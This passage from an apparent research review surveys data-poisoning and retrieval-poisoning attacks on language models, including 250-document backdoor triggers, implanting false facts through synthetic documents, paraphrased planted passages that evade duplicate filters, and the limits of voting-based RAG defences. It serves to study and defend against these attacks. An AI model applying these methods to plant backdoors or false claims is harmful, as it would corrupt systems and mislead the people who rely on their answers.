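A second distinction is whether the attacker corrupts the data used to train a model or the evidence a finished system consults. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks on evidence as a separate category, which includes planting documents where a RAG system will retrieve them. Such an attack may use one document or several that agree. Agreement between sources is harder to define for training data, and experiments so far suggest that repetition matters much more there than the appearance of independence.

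### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

One well-known attack on training data uses hundreds of records but no false corroboration. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text of each. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The models were meant to write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

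A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

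The poisoned documents work by repetition. After each small batch of training text, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make that text slightly more probable, so each poisoned document slightly strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Training doesn't compare documents with one another or depend on who wrote them. All 250 could carry the same byline and come from the same website, as long as they got into the training set.

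The attacker also doesn't need poisoned documents to outnumber honest ones. The trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in honest text, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from that text. This is probably one reason extra clean text did not dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues suggest another, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

A second experiment fits this explanation. In it, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the attack needed more poisoned documents when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model must go through a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text, and that packing the documents together reduces the number of these adjustments.

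It is less clear whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors through three later stages of training. In one test on a 600-million-parameter model with 0.1% poisoned data, the attack success rate was 3.1% before those stages and 1.3% after them. The margins of error overlap, so we cannot tell from this test whether the later training weakened the backdoor. Results from a model that small are also poor evidence about large ones.

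Inspecting training examples one at a time may not reveal the danger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones that shared their task and format, a reliable backdoor appeared. A simplified model suggested that this happened because the poisoned examples alone left it unclear which of their features went with the bad behaviour, and the clean examples showed that it was the trigger. As in the meter attack, the effect depends on how the data combine, but here the attacker benefits from honest data and doesn't need to fake agreement.

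### Teaching a model a false fact

A false fact is usually harder to plant than a meaningless trigger, because honest text contradicts it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied how true and false statements compete in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on text about 52 facts. Some passages gave the right answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The passages imitated news reports, encyclopaedias, forums, social media and academic writing.

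When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the wrong answer in 5 to 9% of cases. At 50%, they gave it in 27 to 33% of cases. At 90% or more, the rate of wrong answers exceeded 55% in every model and reached about 64% in the largest. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the poisoning mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not make the models noticeably less certain. The shift also tended to happen suddenly, after long stretches of training with little change.

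These percentages are shares of the statements about the facts in question, because the training text contained nothing else. Someone who wanted 90% of all statements about the French capital to name Marseille would have to write more about it than the rest of the web combined. For an obscure company like Calder Valves, three records might be everything anyone has written about its certificate. But three short records would hardly be enough to teach a model anything. Even when all the text was false, Churina and colleagues saw a clear shift only after about 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words).

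Metales and colleagues point out that the experiment did not compare copies with independent sources. It therefore shows that frequency matters, but not whether the same number of false passages would have had more effect if they had seemed to come from separate investigations.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that in *Believe It or Not*. They tested whether developers could use training to control what a model treats as true, but an attacker could use the same method. For each of 24 false facts, a language model wrote a large set of documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then implanted one fact at a time by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages.

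One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. After training, the model used the wrong temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most kinds of fact, it kept to the false version even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, or when a second model argued against the false version for four turns. False facts that blatantly contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were much less stable. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

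The researchers also varied the documents to find out what made them effective:

- Consistency with the invented story mattered a great deal, and so did stating it directly. Realism mattered much less.
- The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents hardly mattered. Well-known names, invented names and no names at all gave about the same result.
- Variety had little effect on direct questions about the false fact. But with the total fixed at 40,000, more varied documents made the model much more likely to apply the fact to related problems, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
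- For the more plausible facts, training many times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000 different ones.

The false facts typically took hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. That is eight to forty times as many as the trigger took, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Souly and colleagues scattered their trigger documents throughout a model's original training, while Slocum and colleagues gave a finished model a short extra round of training in which half the documents supported the false fact. Neither experiment shows how many documents would plant a false fact during the original training of a large model.

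### What counts as a source in training data?

When a developer collects training text, each page has an address and usually an owner, and a filter can take these into account. Ordinary training then doesn't use this information, because the model processes only the text. Unless the pages name their publishers, five pages from one website look the same to the model as five pages from five websites.

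A model could in principle treat the names in its training text as sources. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models learn to trust documents that look reliable, but their own tests found no strong effect. However, all the new documents in those tests supported the false fact. The researchers did not test training text in which a respected institution contradicted an unknown website, where credibility would have had more chance to matter.

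On this evidence, someone who can already get text into a training set gains little by making it look as if it came from separate sources. The appearance of independence is more useful earlier, for getting text past whatever decides what to include. The judge in the news-reading system that Metales and colleagues study is one such filter. If it treats agreement as confirmation, false corroboration can get a claim past it, and repetition can then make the model more likely to learn the claim.

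A more common filter removes near-identical texts. Developers use it mainly to stop models from memorising them, but it would also remove most of 250 identical pages. The usual software compares wording, for example by counting the five-word sequences that two texts share, and a thorough paraphrase shares very few with its original. The software that Metales and colleagues tested linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded. A filter that merged all texts with the same meaning would catch the paraphrases, but it would also discard independent reports of the same event.

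Varied documents help an attacker because they are more likely to get past a duplicate filter. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, they also made the false fact affect a wider range of answers.

Training on a false record also makes the damage harder to undo. Deleting the record stops it from influencing a RAG system's later answers, but does not change a model that has already learned from it. Slocum and colleagues found that, when challenged, models abandoned false facts written into their instructions much more easily than false facts implanted by training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap even for a model specially trained to accept facts supplied in its instructions.

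A developer also cannot count on finding the false fact by examining the model. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements by the model's internal activity. The classifiers recognised most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Churina and colleagues reversed up to 56.8% of the wrong answers by replacing some of the poisoned model's internal activity with that of a clean version. This helped them locate the damage, but the method requires a clean version of the model, and an operator who still had one could use it instead.

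### False conclusions split between documents

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a related attack on retrieval in which the planted documents supply different parts of an argument for a claim instead of repeating it. In the paper's example, a user asks which country won the 2018 World Cup. One planted document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other states that the same team won both those Games and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document names Argentina as the World Cup winner, but a model that reads both may draw that conclusion. In the Calder Valves case, one page might give Calder Valves as the new name of a firm called Denby Flow, and another might list a safety certificate for Denby Flow.

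Splitting an argument across two documents differs from false corroboration because neither document supports the conclusion without the other. If a program discards one of them, the conclusion loses its support, but if it discards one of three records that all state the claim, the other two still support it. Requiring several sources might even stop the split attack, because no source states the conclusion.

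The researchers put two such documents among ten retrieved passages and tested the attack on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using questions from three standard collections. The model gave the attacker's answer to 83–90% of the questions. Much of this success came from extra phrases that made the documents seem authoritative, which the attack had up to 25 attempts per question to adjust. Without those phrases, the split argument succeeded on 40–66% of questions. Smaller models were less vulnerable. On one collection, the full attack succeeded on 88% of questions against Gemini but only 46% against the much smaller Llama 2 7B, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker ability to combine facts.

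Filters that look for suspicious passages had mixed results against the split attack. On the same collection, a filter that looks for passages to which the model pays abnormal attention reduced the attack's success rate only to 72%. The same filter held three older attacks, which put the whole false answer or an instruction to give it into a single document, to at most 17%. Another filter, tested on a different collection, cut the split attack's success rate to 15%.

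Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that has the model answer from each document separately and then takes the most common answer. This makes the attack succeed less often, because neither planted document leads to the false conclusion by itself. The defence also makes the system worse at legitimate questions that require facts from several documents. Against false corroboration, it could help the attacker. Each planted record leads to the false answer on its own, so an attacker who plants enough of them can make that answer the most common.

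## Do language models mistake copies for confirmation?

Researchers can measure how much weight a language model gives to documents that agree by showing it the same claim with different supporting documents and recording how its answers change. In these experiments, many small and medium-sized models treated copies as extra evidence. Stronger models often ignored word-for-word repeats, but differently worded reports from the same origin still misled some of them.

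### Three copies in place of one report

Metales and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", and attributed reports of these claims to invented outlets. In the invented world, 80 of the claims were true and 80 were lies, but no model could determine which. A model acting as judge read each claim, with or without supporting reports, and answered True or False.

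Two of the four judges, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), were small models that the researchers ran in compressed form. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of the 80 lies that each judge accepted.

| What the judge read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
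| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, with a false note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

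Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the lies. Showing the judges three copies of a report instead of one raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Llama 3.2 changed its verdict from False to True on 52 lies and phi4 did so on 55, and neither changed a verdict from True to False. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the lies after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance by at most 7 percentage points.

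Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% when it had to choose between True and False could be chance. When the judges could also answer Unsure, Gemini accepted 11% of the lies after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings, so the forced choice had hidden most of the effect of copying. Phi4 showed the same pattern as in the True/False test, accepting 33% of the lies after one report and 96% after three copies.

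Both small judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% of the lies when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers to the longest prompts ended before giving a verdict, and excluding them raises its acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%. Llama 3.2's rate fell to 40% when the unrelated reports were added to the three copies, so prompt length may explain its drop.

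### Outlets, wording and notes

The three copies had the same text whether they came from one outlet or three, yet Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when one outlet had printed all three. It responded to the number of outlet names, while phi4 responded to both the names and the repetition. Neither model had evidence that the outlets had gathered their information separately. Someone promoting Calder Valves would therefore gain by spreading one text over several sites, even if a human reader would notice the duplication at once.

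Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to outlet names and more to wording. It accepted every lie that came in three wordings. This may be reasonable, because different wordings may come from reporters who worked separately, and nothing in the prompt ruled that out. But relying on wording offers little protection against one person who writes all three versions.

Judges were given notes about where the reports came from, to test whether they would use that information. When a note described three identical reports as reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies. Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 79%, but only 20% when there were ten copies. The two small judges did not change significantly. With a plain table of outlets and original sources, and no instruction attached, Flash accepted 49% of the lies and Llama 3.2 accepted 42%, both lower than with the note, but phi4 still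 accepted 88%.

A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any judge, so at least in this test, an attacker could not gain much by claiming independence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the one-source note as a general warning, not as information about the number of sources. The model accepted 64% of the lies when each appeared in a single unlabelled report. Three reprints of a story contain at least as much evidence as the story itself, so a model that counted sources correctly would have accepted at least that share when the note marked three reports as reprints. With the note, Gemini accepted none of the lies and also rejected every true claim about the invented people. A mistaken or malicious note could therefore make the model reject true news.

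The researchers also replaced the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News, but the famous names did not make the models more likely to accept false claims. Identical text under all three names even lowered acceptance, from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because rival organisations seldom publish the same words.

### What invented people can show

Because the people are invented, only the reports can change a judge's answer, but the judges also cannot tell lies from truths. They accepted both at nearly the same rates. The experiment therefore measures how the presentation of evidence affects a verdict, and provides little evidence about how well a model detects falsehood.

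Reports influence a model less when it already knows something about the subject. In tests with false claims about real facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 6% with no report, 31% with three copies of a report and 51% with three differently worded reports. For phi4, the figures were 7%, 24% and 25%. Prior knowledge also limited acceptance of true news. Flash accepted genuine updates to facts it knew at similar rates: 6% with no report, 39% with three copies and 53% with three differently worded reports.

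A model will have read little or nothing about an obscure company, so such a company is closer to an invented person than to a well-known fact. But real pages also contain context, hedges and other claims, and real outlets have reputations, so the acceptance rates are not estimates for a working fact-checker. Newer models had also overtaken the four tested, including the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by late 2026.

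### Repetition against a better source

In the tests with invented people, no report contradicted the lie. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined what happens when sources disagree. It tested 13 publicly downloadable models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read two tables about an invented person, building or other subject. The tables named different invented sources and differed in one detail, such as a nationality. The model had to choose between the two versions.

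When each claim appeared once, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The researchers then showed the social media version twice and the government version once. All 13 models favoured the social media version, even when both copies came from the same account.

A further comparison separated the effect of repeated text from that of an additional source:

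- Showing the table twice under one account's name shifted the models' answer probabilities by 30 percentage points on average.
- Showing it twice under two accounts' names shifted them by 34 points.
- Showing it once, with both accounts named in the heading, shifted them by only 6 points.

A second account thus made little difference unless the text also appeared twice. This seems to conflict with the result for Llama 3.2, which accepted no lies when one outlet printed all three copies. The 13 models here included the same 3-billion-parameter model. The tasks may explain the difference. Metales and colleagues let a judge reject an unsupported claim, whereas Schuster and colleagues made it choose between two versions. Repetition might decide a close choice but not be enough to make a model accept a claim outright.

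Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preference for government sources. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and also told it to consider credibility. Together, these measures reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. As they acknowledge, deleting duplicates would also have worked in such a simple setting, but real collections are harder to clean. They also did not let the models reason step by step, which might have changed the results.

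### Paraphrases and separate documents

The results are less clear with real web pages. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from web searches. Four models first answered without documents. They then read either separate documents or paraphrases of a single document, all supporting the opposite answer.

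| Model | Answers reversed by separate documents | Answers reversed by paraphrases | Average number of separate documents needed | Average number of paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 model | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes that paraphrasing one argument can be more persuasive than adding distinct support. Paraphrases reversed more answers in every model, but they took more documents on average to do it, so adding a document with distinct support may have had more effect than adding another paraphrase. This is uncertain because the averages cover only the answers that changed, and the paraphrases may have changed some that were harder to reverse.

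In either case, the repeats had an effect, and they should not have, because the first version already contained the whole argument. The averages of about two mean that many answers changed only after a second or later version.

An operator can't reliably find out which document led to a model's decision by asking the model. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions.

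### Several papers from one clinical trial

In medical research, sources can share an origin without any attacker being involved. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report and later analyses of side effects, subgroups or long-term results. These papers may contain different information, but they all describe the same patients, so doctors reviewing the evidence are supposed to link them and count them as one trial.

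Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models mistake copies for confirmation. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the model started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then offered it a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

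In one set of calls, the model had to choose which of the two added papers came from an independent study. In separate calls, it received one added paper, assessed all the evidence for the claim and marked whether that evidence included independent corroboration.

When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the independent study in all ten calls for each of three medical topics. But it also marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five assessments of each topic. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, made the same mistake on some topics after answering the direct question correctly.

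In all 45 calls, across nine topics, GPT-5.5 correctly treated exact repeats and cases with no new evidence as adding nothing. It would therefore have scored perfectly on a simple test with duplicated text, even though it failed when different papers reported the same trial.

The result rests on three topics, and the repeated calls mainly show that the model's answers were stable. The error was in how the model labelled the evidence, and its overall verdict on a drug could still be right because a later paper may add useful detail. But a program that relied on these labels to check for independent corroboration would have accepted claims that had none.

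On two further topics, GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the second paper in four of five calls. It stopped making this error when the prompt included study identifiers and an instruction to combine papers by trial, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in all five calls on both topics even with the same instruction.

### Recognising a problem without acting on it

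Models show a similar gap with bad evidence that doesn't involve copying. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put impossible statistics into workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed. One source gave a customer-retention rate with a margin of error far too narrow for its sample of 2,400. When six models reviewed that claim on its own, each identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They were less reliable at identifying the flaws in the other two scenarios, especially the one in marketing data.

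Within the conversation, the models mostly gave weight to the flawed figures. Across the three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a source's description of its method raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. One model called a margin of error suspicious in its written reasoning but still gave the source significant weight. Even a checklist naming the exact errors did not make the models doubt only the impossible figures; where it reduced reliance on those, it also reduced reliance on valid ones.

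Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models often rejected a proposed answer to a reasoning problem when asked to check it, but used it when it arrived as outside evidence. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. Models were more easily persuaded by answers they already considered likely, so a plausible false record should be more effective than an implausible one. Successive pieces of evidence had less combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, which puts some limit on what repetition can do.

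### Models that are told how reports are related

In most of these experiments, a model had to work out how closely the reports were related. Shao and colleagues instead gave models the necessary facts, to test whether they could then weigh dependent evidence correctly. They turned the three-report sources from their calculation into 2,976 test cases, with two sources in each. Each prompt gave the starting probability, the accuracy of the reports, which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors tended to coincide, so the right answer could be calculated exactly.

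Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the right probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Both were recent models when the test ran in late October 2026. They also ignored wording when the origin of a report was clear. Replacing one report with an exact copy or a paraphrase of another changed their answers by at most 0.0006.

Other models did much worse. When three reports from a source were bound to agree, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as about 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna tended to make the opposite mistake, staying too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off, which may explain part of the difference between them.

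The researchers also told the models to count each source once. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so they ignored the evidence that this rule discards. When the reports were fully independent, this caused a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when reports were strongly dependent and less accurate when they were not. A gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting, did almost no harm to the accuracy of any of the four commercial models.

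Opus and Sol were less exact in a follow-up test, where the prompt described the dependence in words and left out some of the figures. Opus matched the full calculation in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. Some mismatches were not errors, because the calculation used information the models no longer had. In one case, Opus valued three agreeing reports at about 1.86 independent ones, while the exact value was 1.70.

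This is the best performance in any of these experiments, but it depends on facts that web pages seldom supply. The test does not show how often current models would infer on their own that sources share an author, especially if that author tried to hide it.

### When a formula combines the reports

Some systems use language models only to read documents, then combine the readings with a formula. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* measures what happens when that formula assumes the readings are independent. In its company-memo tests, a small Claude model had to work out each company's quarterly revenue from three other figures. The formula combined several readings into one estimate, with an interval meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

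The intervals contained the truth 94.0% of the time with one reading of one memo, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. The formula treated every reading as new evidence, so the intervals became much narrower, but averaging the readings reduced the variance of the error by less than a fifth. With 32 readings, the typical error of the final estimate was about 5.5 times as large as the formula implied.

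A second test kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of memos they came from. Intervals that treated the readings as independent contained the truth 40.0% of the time when all 16 came from one memo. They contained it 92.7% of the time when each reading came from a separate memo with its own evidence root, the same rate as for a formula that accounted for which readings shared a memo.

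Knowing which readings shared a memo solved most of the problem. For one memo, the better formula's intervals contained the truth between 85% and 94% of the time, depending on the number of readings. The remaining shortfall came mainly from the model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes. A formula that also accounted for this tendency raised the range to between 94.0% and 95.3%.

These figures come from one small model and one artificial task. They also measure overconfidence produced by a formula, since the model never had to decide how much weight to give its own repeated readings.

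### People and false consensus

People make similar mistakes. Economists call treating related pieces of information as independent "correlation neglect". *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, published in 2019, in which people systematically counted information from a common source more than once. That year, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil described an "illusion of consensus", a failure to distinguish true consensus from false.

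Repetition also affects people, even without a new source. Schuster and colleagues compare their results with the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement, true or false, as more accurate after a single repetition. In one of the older psychological studies they cite, this effect outweighed the credibility of the source, much as a repeated social media table outweighed a government one.

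None of the model experiments gave people the same tasks, so they cannot show whether models are more easily misled than people. The resemblance may come partly from training on text that reflects human judgements about whom to trust. It is incomplete, though, since most of the 13 models slightly favoured women over men as sources, whereas the studies of people that Schuster and colleagues cite found the reverse.

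## How can a few planted documents outvote the rest?

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose which documents a model read, but in a working RAG system a search program chooses them. This helps an attacker whose documents are a tiny share of the collection. Suppose a company keeps a million documents and an attacker adds three that support the same false answer to one question. The planted documents make up only 0.0003% of the collection. But when somebody asks that question, the search program gives the model only the five documents it ranks as most relevant. Nearly all of the million are about something else, so the planted three compete with a handful of honest documents. If all three rank in the top five, they make up 60% of what the model reads.

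This effect is called retrieval concentration. It can be measured by occupancy, m/k, where k is the number of passages the model reads and m is how many of them the attacker planted. With k = 5, the attacker has a majority when m is 3 or more.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the attack that most later studies build on. The attacker chooses a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook, then adds a few texts to the collection without being able to read it or query the model. The search program must pick each text for that question, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading that text alone. With five such texts per question added to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set.

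Each planted text is meant to work alone, so the attack does not depend on agreement among them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, and its attack still outperformed earlier ones. An undefended system can therefore be misled without a majority of planted texts. A majority becomes important when the system counts how many texts support each answer.

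In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (The Web Conference 2027), Li, Guo and Xu measured how often planted passages make up a majority of what a model reads. In each of four runs, they took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and planted three passages per question, worded differently but supporting the same wrong answer. The model read five passages per question. These included at least one planted passage in 94.1% of cases and all three, a majority, in 52.9%. When at least one was included, an undefended 7-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time.

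### Defences that count passages

One defence is to stop any single passage from dominating the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first such defence with a mathematical guarantee. The model reads each passage separately and either answers the question or outputs "I don't know", so a planted passage cannot affect the answers drawn from the others. The software then extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each one and drops the rare ones. Finally, the model writes a reply from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

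Under the researchers' settings for short questions, when all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword survives if it occurs in at least two of those answers. An attacker therefore needs only two planted passages to get a false name onto the list, though one alone is not enough.

A second version of RobustRAG builds the reply word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns after reading each passage. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far one passage can shift the total.

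The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG takes a plain vote. If the leading answer is more than m votes ahead among the honest passages that remain, m planted passages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for about 70% of the multiple-choice questions and for 26 to 38% of the short-answer ones, depending on the model and the test set. An attack might still fail on the remaining questions, and in trials with two real attacks, the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time.

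The guaranteed share shrinks as the number of planted passages grows, and reaches zero when five in ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that no defence of this kind could do better, because even a person relying only on those passages could not find the right answer unless the useful honest ones outnumbered the planted ones.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement among whole documents. The model again answers from each document separately. A second model compares the answers in pairs and marks the contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked search results. The first model then answers the question from the documents in that set.

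Suppose the purchasing program used this method on five pages about Calder Valves. Three are the planted records, and the other two, from the certifying body and a trade journalist, report that the company has no certificate. The planted records contradict both honest pages but not one another, so they form the largest consistent set. The program would keep them and discard the two honest pages, including the certifying body's own.

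ReliabilityRAG has two guarantees, and neither covers this case. The first allows for errors in detecting contradictions. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting a planted document falls towards zero as the number of documents grows. The second assumes that the software detects every contradiction between honest and planted documents and finds none among the honest ones. If fewer than half the documents are planted, it then selects all the honest documents and no others. Three planted documents out of five exceed both limits, and two out of five are covered only if detection is perfect.

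Shen and colleagues expect such majorities to be rare on the web, because search engine companies have worked for more than two decades to prevent manipulation of their rankings. For the same reason, Shen and colleagues use rank to break ties. Xiang and colleagues agree that an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results, but they do not treat rank as evidence of reliability, since attackers can manipulate it. In a test with 50 documents per question, a version of ReliabilityRAG that samples documents by rank still performed reasonably well when 40% were planted. However, the conditions were favourable because every honest document was relevant and the planted ones held the lowest ranks.

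### Two can be enough

Li and colleagues tested both defences on their five-passage task. For short answers, both methods choose the answer that the most passages support, and they gave identical results. The table shows those results alongside a simple calculation. The calculation assumes that a planted passage always leads to the false answer, and that an honest passage leads to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and otherwise to no answer or to one that no other passage shares.

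| Planted passages among five | Measured attack success | Calculated: right answer wins | Calculated: tie | Calculated: false answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The attack's success rate jumps most when two passages are planted, before the attacker has a majority. The two planted passages always agree, but the three honest ones may include an irrelevant page or one that the model misreads, and the right answer wins outright only if all three support it. The honest passages in the experiment were probably less helpful than the calculation assumes, because the undefended system answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly even without an attack. With three planted passages, the measured rate stays well below 100%, partly because the model does not always adopt the answer in a planted passage.

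Questions that attract more planted passages may also be harder, so these measurements do not isolate the effect of the number of passages. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which they kept the question and the honest evidence fixed and varied the number of planted passages. Attack success was 6.4% with none, because the model sometimes made the same mistake unprompted. It rose to 48.4% with one planted passage, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three. This test used the undefended system, and there the first passage accounted for most of the increase. As a rough comparison, voting halved the attack's success when one planted passage got through but made no difference when three did.

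Across all cases where planted passages got through, voting reduced attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. These results don't contradict the guarantees, which don't cover sets of passages in which the honest ones are outnumbered or disagree. The experiment tested a simplified form of each defence on a small model.

Voting works better when the model reads more passages, because three planted passages make up at most 15% of twenty. With twenty passages (k = 20), voting cut attack success from 51.7% to 20.5%. But the small model performed poorly with that much text, answering only 20.4% of clean questions correctly without a defence. An attacker could also plant more passages.

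### Six passages in different words

A search program that removes near-identical passages before the vote would stop an attacker who pastes the same text several times. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) presents a test set of attacks that avoid this defense. The set contains 2,982 groups of six planted passages. The passages in each group are "polymorphic", meaning they support the same answer in different wording. A filter that flags passages that share at least 60% of their words caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups.

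To separate the effect of wording from the luck of the search, Lee and Kim fixed what the model read: six planted passages, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. On 500 questions, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 responded as follows:

| Model's response | Six near-identical copies | Six different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
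| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varying the wording of the planted documents, instead of copying the same text, made the attack more than five times as successful. Copies had much more influence on phi4 in the tests by Metales and colleagues, but phi4 was given no evidence against the false claim and had to choose between True and False. In this experiment, the model was also given two passages with the right answer and could decline to answer.

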